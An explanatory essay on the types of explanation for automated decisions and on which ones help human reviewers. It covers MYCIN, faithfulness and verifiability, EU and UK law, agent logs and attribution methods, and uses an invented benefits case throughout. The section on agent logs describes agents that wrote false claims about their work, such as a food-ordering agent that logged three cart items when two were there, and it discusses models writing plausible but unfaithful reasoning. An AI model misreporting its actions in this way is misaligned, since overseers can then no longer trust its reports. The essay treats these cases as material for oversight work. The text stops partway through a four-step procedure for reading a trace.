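# Types of explanation for automated decisions and which ones human reviewers can use

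## Three ways to explain an automated decision

An automated decision is a choice about a particular case that a computer system makes or proposes, such as whether to grant a loan, which drug to prescribe or whether to stop a benefit. Some systems carry out their decisions unaided, while others only make recommendations. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the second arrangement AI-advised decision making. The system recommends an answer for one case, sometimes with an explanation, and a person considers these along with the case itself before making the final decision. This person is the reviewer, who can approve, change or stop the decision. The reviewer and the person affected by the decision want different things from an explanation. Someone who loses a benefit wants to know what happened and how to contest it, while the reviewer has to find out whether the decision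 is wrong.

Researchers have been building explanations into automated decision systems since the 1970s, and their reasons have changed little. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Diez, 2004) says that without an explanation, people cannot reject a wrong recommendation and are reluctant to accept a right one. The work began with expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as written rules and chain those rules together to reach a conclusion. The best known is MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed infections and recommended drugs for them. Much of the vocabulary for explanations comes from attempts to work out what MYCIN could not explain.

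### Trace, strategy and justification

Southwick's *Explaining reasoning* (1991) reviewed the first fifteen years of this work and sorted the explanations into three categories. A "reasoning trace" explanation lists the steps and rules that led to the conclusion. A "strategic" explanation describes how the system approached the problem. A "deep" explanation gives the underlying reason for the conclusion by tying it to a causal model of the subject.

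His example is a car-repair program that concluded a clogged fuel filter made the engine die. The trace explanation is that the driver reported spluttering, and the program has a rule that a spluttering engine may mean a faulty filter. The strategic explanation is that the engine has three subsystems to check, and the program started with the fuel system because the symptoms suggested a fault there. The deep explanation is that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails.

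A mechanic could use each of these differently. The deep version would help someone who had never heard of fuel filters see that the conclusion makes sense. Only the strategic version lists other subsystems, which may still need checking. The trace is the only one that includes what the driver reported, which is the evidence most likely to be false.

Southwick also illustrates the distinction with a logical example. Suppose a program has the fact P and the rules P → R and R → S, from which it concludes S. The trace is "S because P, P → R and R → S". The strategic explanation is that the program selected P → R because it takes rules from left to right. The deep explanation is that P → R holds because P → P′ and P′ → R, and those two links may have to come from another database. Traces probably became the most common kind because they need only the rules already in the system, whereas a strategic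 explanation needs some representation of the system's order of work and a deep explanation needs a second body of knowledge about the subject.

### The tetracycline rule

Southwick took the underlying analysis from William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN project, who developed it after trying to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. Clancey found that the rules left out most of what a student needs, as he recounts in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. His usual example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to patients under eight (seven in some versions). In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalled that he knew what all the words in the rule meant but still could not see why it was correct.

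He lacked a causal chain. Tetracycline settles in a child's growing bones, and the permanent teeth discolour. This is an undesirable change to the body, so the doctor should not give the drug. MYCIN could replay its rules on request, through the commands WHY and HOW, but it had no record of why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions.

Clancey proposed that there are three kinds of knowledge behind a rule like this one. Structure is the set of categories that organises the rules and lets a system find the relevant ones. Strategy is the plan that orders goals and hypotheses. Support is the reason the rule holds. Southwick applies all three to tetracycline. Structure classifies the rule by its conditions and consequences, strategy amounts to "consider side effects before prescribing", and support is the fact about children's teeth. Clancey's own fully worked example is a rule about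 meningitis in patients who take steroids. Its support is that steroids weaken the immune response, leaving them open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body.

Support matters to a reviewer because it shows when to break the rule, which a trace of the rule alone does not. Clancey points out that tetracycline won't kill a child but the infection might, in which case the doctor may have to accept stained teeth.

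Clancey later became more cautious about what a justification proves. In 1983 he had treated support as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, and wrote that people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change. His earlier work had hinted at this, because physicians he asked to justify rules they believed and followed very often could not. So whether people can justify a rule does not show whether it is sound or still fits the circumstances.

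### Different names for the same kinds

Later authors kept the three-way division but changed the labels. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, gave auditors three types of explanation, called trace, justification and strategy. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, add that a trace usually answers "how" and a justification generally answers "why".

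| | Record of the steps | Reasons the decision is right | Plan of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clancey (kinds of knowledge) | structure | support | strategy |
| Southwick | reasoning trace | deep | strategic |
| Ye and Johnson | trace | justification | strategy |
| Gönül and colleagues | trace, or line of reasoning | justification | strategic |

The columns match only roughly. Clancey's structure is knowledge that a trace can draw on, not a trace itself. Southwick's "deep" explanation needs a causal model, whereas a justification can also rest on a law or a principle. This second difference is large for administrative decisions, because no natural mechanism sets an earnings limit at 1,300 a month. "Justification" is therefore the better name for the general kind. "Decision trace" is safer than "reasoning trace", which now usually means the text that a language model writes before its answer.

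### One wrong decision, explained three ways

In this invented case, a benefits agency runs a system that compares claims with payroll data and proposes which payments to stop. A caseworker reviews each proposal. For one claimant, the system finds a payroll record of 1,450 a month, which is above the benefit's earnings limit of 1,300, and proposes to stop the payment. But the record belongs to a different person with the same name. The claimant earns less than the limit and should keep the benefit.

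The decision trace might read:

> The system read the claim, which has an earnings limit of 1,300 a month. It searched the payroll file for the claimant's name and found a record showing 1,450 a month. It then applied the earnings rule, which stops the payment if monthly earnings exceed the limit. Because 1,450 exceeds 1,300, it proposed stopping the payment.

Every line of this trace is accurate. The mistake is visible in the second sentence, but a caseworker would recognize it only if they already suspected that a name is a poor way to find a person. A shorter trace that began with the figure of 1,450 would be just as accurate and would contain no sign of the mix-up.

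The justification:

> The benefit is for people with low earnings. Under the scheme's rules, anyone who earns more than 1,300 a month no longer qualifies. The claimant earns 1,450 a month. The payment should therefore stop.

The rule in this justification is real and the conclusion follows, so a caseworker who checks the logic will find no error. But the third sentence is false, and nothing in the text shows this. The justification does make clear that the conclusion depends on that sentence, which helps a caseworker who then asks for the evidence behind it. A caseworker who doesn't ask will probably find this the most reassuring of the three explanations.

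The strategic explanation:

> The aim was to find claims that no longer meet the conditions. The system checked earnings first, because excess earnings end more claims than any other cause. It searched for a payroll record by name. When it found earnings over the limit, it stopped without comparing identity numbers or contacting the claimant.

This explanation comes closest because it identifies the check that would have caught the error, but it doesn't show whether that check would have failed in this case. It is this helpful only because the designers made the system report what it left out. If it ended at "looked for a payroll record by name", it would be no more helpful than the trace.

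None of the three explanations is enough for the caseworker to know the answer. Somebody has to open the payroll record and compare its identity number with the one on the claim.

The most useful kind of explanation depends on the error, so strategic explanations are not always best. Suppose the payroll record did belong to the claimant, but the limit had risen to 1,500 the month before and nobody had updated the system. The strategic explanation would then describe a sensible approach, and the trace would show the old limit without indicating that it was out of date. But if a justification cited the regulation by number, the caseworker could look it up and find the new limit.

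### When there are no rules to replay

All of this assumes that somebody wrote the rules down, and a neural network has no such rules. It is a very large calculation whose numerical settings come from training on examples, and it contains no line such as "if earnings exceed 1,300". *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (2017) covers 217 papers on systems that give advice. In it, Nunes and Jannach describe the explanations of early expert systems as often little more than a log of the rules applied, and they expect useful explanations to be harder still to generate when the output comes from a complex neural network. An agency can still log the network's inputs and outputs and the databases the system consulted, but a caseworker cannot read the arithmetic that turns the inputs into outputs.

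A language model, a neural network that produces text, complicates matters further because it can write a fluent explanation of any of the three kinds on request. Sometimes this is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate process produces after the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a typical design, in which an extra component learns from example explanations to write a text for each of the model's decisions. It learns to write convincing reasons, but nothing guarantees that those reasons had any part in the decision. Lacave and Diez describe expert-system work from around 1990 that already separated explaining from reasoning on purpose, because people who explain a solution don't recount every step either, and sometimes add arguments that played no part in finding it. That explainer did at least take clues from the actual reasoning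 as its input. If the agency's system were a language model, it could produce the justification above word for word after settling on a stop for a different reason, such as the claim's resemblance to others that ended in one.

The alternative is to read the model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought. The model writes this text before its answer, so the text could influence the answer, though how much it does is disputed. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that a chain of thought was never really the model's own reasoning. It cites a study in which Anthropic traced the internal computation of one of its older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found cases where the model made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

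That view looks too strong. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual steps matter by having small models finish a mathematics problem many times from each point in the written reasoning. Some steps mattered a great deal. In one geometry problem, two passages of self-checking read almost alike, but the first left the model's chance of reaching its final answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. On hard competition problems, nearly every response had at least one step that affected the outcome, but a reviewer could not tell which from the wording. Du and colleagues also asked other language models to pick out the important steps, and they did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. Easier problems had fewer steps that mattered. This may not carry over from mathematics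 to casework, but if it does, the written reasoning behind a comparison as simple as 1,450 with 1,300 may have little effect on the result.

### Faithfulness and verifiability

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and so loses something. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

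Verifiability is the degree to which an explanation lets a reviewer tell a right decision from a wrong one. Fok and Weld illustrate it with a maze. A system answers that a route to the exit exists and highlights one. The reviewer follows the line with a finger and knows within seconds whether the route works. How the system found the route makes no difference, and the highlighted line may bear no resemblance to the search that produced it. This explanation is verifiable without having to be faithful. (It works better in one direction than the other, because a highlighted route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no route exists.)

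The opposite case, a faithful explanation that doesn't help a reviewer judge the decision, is common in practice. For example, a simple formula that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might come with a list of the exact weights it gave to age, prior convictions and other factors. The list is completely faithful because the formula uses those weights to calculate the score, but a judge who reads it still can't tell whether the prediction about this defendant is correct. The decision trace in the benefits case has the same weakness. It reports exactly what the system did but doesn't show that the system looked up the wrong person. An explanation that set the two identity numbers side by side would expose the error at once, even if the system had never compared them.

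Southwick proposed a similar idea in 1991, judging an explanation by whether it enables the user to act on the conclusion or refute it. Fok and Weld go further and call faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to how well people decide with a system's advice. Jacovi and Goldberg would disagree. They imagine a judge who takes an explanation of a reoffending score to be the model's real reasoning, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

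The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions and exclude debugging and auditing systems. The caseworker needs the two identity numbers to save this claimant's payment, while the agency needs a faithful record of what the system did before it can find out how many other claims were matched by name alone.

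## What the reviewer has to establish

A reviewer may have to answer different questions, such as whether to stop one payment or how many other claims the system has mishandled. The table lists five, with the kind of explanation that can help with each.

| Question | Explanation that can help | In the benefits case | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the facts right? | Decision trace that gives the source of each fact | The figure of 1,450 came from a payroll record found by name | The identity numbers on the record and the claim |
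| Does the rule apply? | Justification that cites the rule | Earnings above 1,300 end the benefit | The current regulation and its exceptions |
| Was anything left out? | Strategic explanation | The system did not compare identity numbers or contact the claimant | Doing the missing check |
| Is the system working as designed? | Decision traces from many cases | Other claims may also have the wrong person's earnings | Comparing a sample of traces with the specification |
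| May the agency make this decision at all? | A legal justification, which has to come from the agency | The agency may have to hear from the claimant before it stops a payment | The law that gives the agency its powers |

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. If the specification called for a search by name, the system is working as designed even when it proposes to stop the wrong person's payment. The legal question is also easy to miss, because a justification can appear to settle it by citing the earnings rule, which only covers who qualifies. If another rule requires the agency to write to claimants and wait fourteen days for a reply, stopping the payment today would be unlawful even if the claimant did earn 1,450.

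### Why the explanation has to make checking possible

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the caseworker check the system's answer in each case. The goal is what they call complementary performance, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. A caseworker who accepts every proposal does only as well as the system, and one who ignores every proposal gains nothing from having it. To do better than both, the caseworker must tell right proposals from wrong ones.

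They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. One such problem asks whether three colours are enough to colour every point in a network so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can take a very long search, but checking one only takes a single pass through the links. Similarly, with a useful explanation, the system does the slow search and the reviewer only has to do a quick check.

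Explanations of how a system reached its answer rarely let a reviewer check whether the answer is right. Most of the experiments that Fok and Weld review used feature importance, which shows how much each part of the input contributed to the output, often by highlighting words. In one of their examples, a system says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, which is all the reader needs to check the answer. In another, a system judges a film review to be positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, but the highlights don't show that the review ends by calling the film terrible.

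An account of the reasoning might still help by exposing an obvious flaw, as when a program diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom works. Systems often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, so the reviewer sees no flaw. A system can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, so a reviewer who notices the flaw still has to work the case out from scratch and saves no time.

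Finally, Fok and Weld argue that for many tasks, no explanation can make the answer easy to check. Nobody can verify whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, because that depends partly on future events. They draw a parallel with group psychology. A group can solve a mathematical puzzle if just one member has the right answer and can demonstrate it to the others. On a matter of judgement, no member can prove an answer right, so the group can only try to agree.

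In the benefits case, the caseworker can check whether the payroll record belongs to the claimant. If the system had instead scored claimants on how likely they were to hide income in future, no explanation would have let the caseworker verify the score.

As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations in 24 of these did not allow verification. In 21 of the 24, the person and system together did not outperform the better of the two alone. In the other three they did, but they also did when people saw only the recommendation and the system's confidence. The explanations in the remaining five results allowed verification, and in all five the person and system together outperformed either alone.

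This very clean split is probably weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were out, and the five successes came from a maze task and four question-answering tasks, none of which resembles casework.

### Easy, ambiguous and laborious decisions

*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) examines how the difficulty of a decision changes the effect of an explanation. In the study, 200 people read short biographies and picked each subject's profession from five options, such as surgeon or professor. Everyone saw a suggestion from a simple statistical model, and 97 also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against it. The analysis used 14 biographies that the model got wrong. The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each biography without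 the model's help.

On the easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted the wrong suggestion less often than people who didn't. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones, people who saw the highlights agreed with the model slightly more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that someone who is unsure of the answer has nothing to check the model against.

The result is only suggestive. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the wrong suggestion (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). Wrong suggestions also misled people at every level of difficulty, with or without highlights. Zhang and colleagues warn against generalising from the result because the study used one task and one style of explanation.

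"Difficult" here means ambiguous, with several professions seeming plausible. A decision can also be difficult because it takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier maze experiment, in which explanations that made checking easy reduced over-reliance on the harder mazes. A large maze takes a long time to solve but has a clear answer. Much casework also involves long files and definite facts, so the finding that explanations help only with easy decisions should not discourage an agency whose cases are merely long.

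### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

Suppose that redoing a case from scratch takes R minutes and checking the explanation takes C minutes. Suppose also that in a share p of cases the check doesn't settle the matter, and the reviewer has to redo the case anyway. Checking first then takes C + pR minutes on average, which is less than R only if

C < (1 − p)R.

When an explanation fails a check, the caseworker has to redo the claim from the file. If redoing a claim takes 40 minutes, an explanation that takes 5 minutes to check and fails one time in ten cuts the average to 9 minutes. If the check takes 30 minutes and fails three times in ten, the average rises to 42 minutes, and the caseworker would do better to ignore the explanation and start from the file.

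How much the caseworker has to establish depends a lot on whether the decision is to stop or grant a benefit. One disqualifying fact is enough to stop a benefit, so the caseworker has to confirm only that fact and the rule that makes it disqualifying. This means checking that the record is the claimant's, the amount and period are right, the limit is current and no exception applies. Granting a benefit requires every condition to hold, so if an explanation proves only one, the caseworker still has most of the checking to do.

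Checking a choice between options is harder still. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the system has to recommend the nearest. A line to the recommended exit shows that the exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest. They conjecture that showing the shortest route to each exit would solve the problem. This would help, but the reader would still have to trust that each line is the shortest route to its exit. A doctor reviewing a recommended drug has the same problem, since it is easier to confirm that the drug is suitable than that no better one exists.

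### Two ways to grade reliance

Fok and Weld distinguish two meanings of appropriate reliance on a system. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts a recommendation that turns out to be right or rejects one that turns out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when the person accepts a recommendation because the system was more likely to be right than they were, and rejects it otherwise, regardless of whether the recommendation turns out to be right.

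They prefer the strategy-graded definition. Their main example is two identical loan applications that get the same recommendation from the system. One borrower repays and the other defaults. Under the outcome-graded definition, following the advice was appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

The reviewer's estimate of how likely the system is to be right should depend on what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who knows only the system's past accuracy should always defer to whichever of them has the better record, which can never produce complementary performance, where the two together do better than either alone. Knowledge of the particular case can make this possible. Photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know the photo would come out too dark. A caseworker who learns that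 the system matched a very common name should likewise think it less likely to be right about that claim.

Strategy-graded reliance is a fairer measure of the caseworker but a poor measure of the review. Suppose the system is right 97% of the time and caseworkers working alone are right 90% of the time. Based on past accuracy, accepting every proposal is a sound strategy, but it stops none of the wrong ones. An agency that set up the review to protect claimants therefore has to count the errors that got through. This is why over-reliance, which usually means accepting a wrong decision, is an outcome-graded term.

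Catching errors isn't always enough either, because the reviewer may still have to find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine a system that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, with explanations so good that reviewers always know when it is wrong. A reviewer who is 80% accurate alone reaches only 82% with this system, and one who is 50% accurate reaches 55%. This matters less in the benefits case, because if stopping the payment is wrong, the right answer is to continue it.

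### Reviewing the system instead of the case

Much of the argument about verification reverses for someone auditing the system. When the program highlighted a mark outside the lung, the doctor still had to work out the diagnosis, but an auditor would count the highlight as a finding, because a program that relies on stray marks will fail on other patients too. If the program had given a persuasive but invented reason instead, it would have hidden this flaw from the auditor.

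In practice the two roles overlap. Fok and Weld rank verifiability above faithfulness for "a single isolated decision", but they accept that faithful explanations may help people build a better picture of a system over time. A caseworker reviews hundreds of claims from the same system, so one who learns from faithful traces that the system matches by name will know what to check on every later claim.

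### What the law requires, and for whom

European law includes duties to explain decisions and to have a person review them. Most of the duties to explain are owed to the person affected by the decision.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would more likely rely on an authorising law, which must contain its own suitable safeguards. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

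Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have given these articles more force. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse someone a loan. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, although SCHUFA had argued that the bank made the decision. By the same logic, if an agency's caseworkers approve nearly everything its system recommends, the system might legally be making the decisions. But the ruling concerned two separate companies and may not apply within a single agency.

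The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led to a customer being refused a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. So the explanation has to be faithful, but a raw decision trace would probably not qualify. In the benefits case, the agency could tell the claimant that the payment would have continued if the recorded earnings had been 1,300 or less instead of 1,450, and the claimant would see at once that the 1,450 figure was wrong.

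Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, people can ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include deciding whether to grant or withdraw public benefits. The right covers decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output, so it still applies when a caseworker has approved the proposal. But it applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that the GDPR may therefore limit the right's practical effect. The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively.

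The articles of the AI Act that help the reviewer are 13 and 14. Article 13 requires the developer to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output.

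These two articles do not apply yet. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same date and attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. An agency that installs its system before 2 December 2027 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply.

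Whether Article 86 applies yet is less clear. It is outside the deferred part of the Act, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" have been deferred, so a claimant who relied on it today might well lose.

The UK has guidance as well as law. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes six types of explanation:

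- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision, in plain language.
- **Responsibility:** who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review.
- **Data:** what information went into the decision, and how the system used it.
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- **Safety and performance:** what it did to make the system accurate, secure and reliable.
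- **Impact:** how it considered and monitored the effects on individuals and society.

The rationale type combines a justification with parts of a decision trace, and the data type covers the inputs a trace would record. No type corresponds to a strategic explanation, so an organisation could provide all six without mentioning a check that its system skipped. The ICO lists staff and auditors among the possible audiences, but says the primary aim is to justify a result to the individual it affects. The guidance isn't binding. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (Leslie and Briggs, 2021), a workbook based on it, states that the guidance is not a statutory code of practice. The guidance also predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions.

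| Duty or guidance | Whom it mainly serves | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15: information about the logic | Affected person | On request, usually after the decision |
| GDPR Article 22: limits on solely automated decisions, human intervention | Affected person | Can force a real review before the decision; intervention and contest come after |
| AI Act Article 86: explanation of the decision | Affected person | After the decision |
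| AI Act Article 13: transparency and instructions | Organisation using the system, and so its reviewers | Before the decision, from December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 14: human oversight | Reviewer | Before the decision and during use, from December 2027 |
| ICO guidance: six types of explanation | Affected person, then staff and auditors | Mostly after the decision |

Even Article 14 does not require anyone to show the reviewer the evidence for a particular case. A system could comply with good instructions, a clear display and a working override button, without ever showing the caseworker the two identity numbers. The claimant could often settle the question faster than the caseworker, since people generally know whether they have worked for the employer on a payroll record. But none of these duties requires the agency to volunteer that record to the claimant before it stops the payment.

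## Reading a decision trace

In the benefits case, the caseworker needs to know where the figure of 1,450 came from. The decision trace is the explanation most likely to show this, but only if the system's designers chose to record the figure's source. An expert system's trace is a chain of rules, and an AI agent's trace is a log that can have hundreds of entries. Some systems have no steps to record, so the reviewer gets a list of influential inputs instead.

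### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective on the project, recounts that Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the LISP code for the rule MYCIN was considering. The team then translated the rules into English so physicians could read them. Randall Davis turned the command into WHY, added HOW, and made the system keep a record of the whole consultation.

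*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) calls this record the history tree. MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could identify one, and each unknown condition in those rules became a new goal. The tree has an entry for every goal, which lists any question MYCIN asked the physician, the rules it tried, and the condition that failed in any unsuccessful rule. WHY moves up the tree towards the main goal, and HOW moves down it towards the evidence.

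In one example, MYCIN prompts the physician to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN displays Rule 37 and a message that the answer will help determine the organism's category. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence, rated 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. The physician types WHY again to move up a level, and learns that the category is needed because Rule 3 uses it to identify the organism.

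The physician then goes down the tree by asking HOW MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. The reply cites Rule 27, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the physician asks HOW MYCIN established that the organism is gram-negative, the reply is "You said so", with the number of the question the physician had answered.

This last reply traces MYCIN's reasoning back to its input. If someone misread the stain, further questions to MYCIN won't reveal the error, and the physician has to check the slide. In the benefits case, asking HOW about the claimant's earnings would likewise lead to the payroll search, and the caseworker would then have to open the payroll record.

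*Explanation* (1980) is a chapter on TEIRESIAS, the program that contained Davis's explanation commands. It divides the design into four steps. First, the designers choose the smallest operation to record, which in MYCIN was one attempt to use a rule. Second, they make the system record every such operation. Third, they choose a framework for understanding the record, in this case the tree of goals. Fourth, they write a program that uses this framework to answer questions.

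The choice of which operations to record limits what a trace can explain. Much of MYCIN's final drug selection ran in ordinary LISP code instead of rules, so the WHY and HOW commands could not explain it. Similarly, if the benefits system recorded "looked up earnings: 1,450" as a single operation, the trace would not show that it had searched by name.

### What an agent's log records

An AI agent is usually a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a database search, and other software carries it out and returns the result. The model then chooses its next action. According to *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026), the raw log of this loop contains the agent's actions, the tools it called and what they returned, along with timestamps, call identifiers and other technical data. The paper reduces this to six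 types of entry: the user's request, tool inputs, tool outputs, the model's reflections, errors and the final response.

They keep tool inputs separate from tool outputs because the model writes the inputs, while the outputs come from outside it. If the benefits system were an agent, its log might include these entries:

| Log entry | Who or what produced it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
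| Search payroll file by claimant's name | Model | The search did not use an identity number |
| One record found: 1,450 a month, with an identity number | Payroll database | The file contains this record under that name |
| "I have confirmed the claimant's earnings" | Model | The model wrote this sentence |
| Change payment status to "stop" | Model | The model requested the change |
| Payment status changed | Benefits system | The change took effect |

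The sentence about confirming the earnings is the one most likely to mislead a caseworker, because it matches no recorded event. The model searched once and did not confirm the earnings. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which a food-ordering agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The person overseeing it believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two items.

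*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) recommends linking each intention in the model's output to the action that followed and its result, so that reviewers can see mismatches. They can then check the model's statements about events, but a log can't show whether the written reasoning produced the decision.

Tool outputs can mislead too. The payroll record is genuine and the database returned it correctly, but it belongs to someone else. Still, the caseworker can open the record behind a tool output and check it, which the model's sentence doesn't let them do.

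### Explaining a decision that has no steps

Many automated decisions come from a classifier, a model that turns inputs into a category or score. A classifier may have no rules or tool calls to record, so reviewers have to use post-hoc explanations instead of a trace. An input attribution (also called feature importance) scores each input's contribution to the result. A counterfactual describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result.

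Suppose that the agency replaces its earnings rule with a classifier that scores claims and proposes to stop any payment that scores 60 or more. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that it has only two inputs. E is 1 if the payroll search finds earnings above the limit and 0 otherwise, and A is 1 if the claimant moved house in the past year and 0 otherwise. The caseworker can't see inside the classifier, but it behaves like this formula:

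score = 20 + 30E + 10A + 20EA

The last term adds 20 points only if both inputs are 1. They are both 1 for this claimant, so the score is 80.

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, compares the claim with a baseline. If the baseline is a claim with neither feature, which scores 20, SHAP has 60 points to divide between the two inputs. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

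| Order | Points from E | Points from A |
|---|---|---|
| E first, then A | 30 | 30 |
| A first, then E | 50 | 10 |
| Average | 40 | 20 |

LIME, another common method, makes altered copies of the claim, gets the classifier's score for each, and fits a simple additive formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. With weights of 1 for the original, ½ for each copy with one change, and ¼ for the copy with two changes, LIME attributes about 43 points to the payroll record and 23 to the move.

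The counterfactual scores are 30 without the payroll record and 50 without the move. Both are below the threshold of 60, so either change alone would have kept the payment going.

These explanations all describe the classifier correctly, but they leave different impressions. SHAP makes the payroll record look twice as important as the move, although removing either would have changed the decision. SHAP's numbers also depend on the baseline. If the agency compared the claim with a claim from someone who had also moved, the payroll record would get 50 points and the move would get none.

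The counterfactuals are probably the most useful to the caseworker, because they translate directly into checks of whether the payroll record is the claimant's and whether the claimant moved. But no method of this kind can reveal the mix-up by itself, because the classifier received E = 1 as a fact.

### Attributions compared with traces

Chaduvula and colleagues tested whether attributions can also explain what agents do. They began with classifiers that sorted job adverts into IT and non-IT, where attributions worked fairly well. When the researchers altered the inputs slightly, the ranking of influential words stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for a simple model and 0.61 for a small neural network.

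They then collected logs from agents doing 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-research tasks. A language model, GPT-5, read each log without knowing whether the agent had succeeded, and marked six kinds of fault. On the airline tasks, the clearest sign of failure was losing track of the state of the task, such as which bookings had already changed. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of the runs with this fault and 73.5% of the runs without it. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones having the fault. (The paper's overall results list 22 failures and 28 successes, and it does not explain the difference.)

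To get attributions, the researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no marks, one for each fault. They then trained a simple model to predict success from these marks and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked the faults by their influence across all the runs, but it could not show where a particular run went wrong. The logs could show this because a mark in a log can point to a specific step.

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that diagnosing agents requires traces, with attributions as a supplement. This seems right, but their experiment adds little support. SHAP received only the six marks, not the steps themselves, so it could not have located a fault. They also leave human checks of such diagnoses to future work, so it's unclear how often GPT-5's marks were correct.

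GPT-5 marked incorrect tool use in 45% of the successful airline runs but only 32% of the failed ones. Agents often make a clumsy tool call and then recover, so a reviewer who rejected every decision whose trace showed a mistake would reject many good ones.

### A procedure for reading a trace

A reviewer can work through a trace in four steps:

1. Check the inputs. Follow each fact back to a document, a database record or a person's answer. In the benefits case, the facts are the earnings of 1,450 and the limit of 1,300. If a fact leads back only to something the model wrote, it has no source yet.
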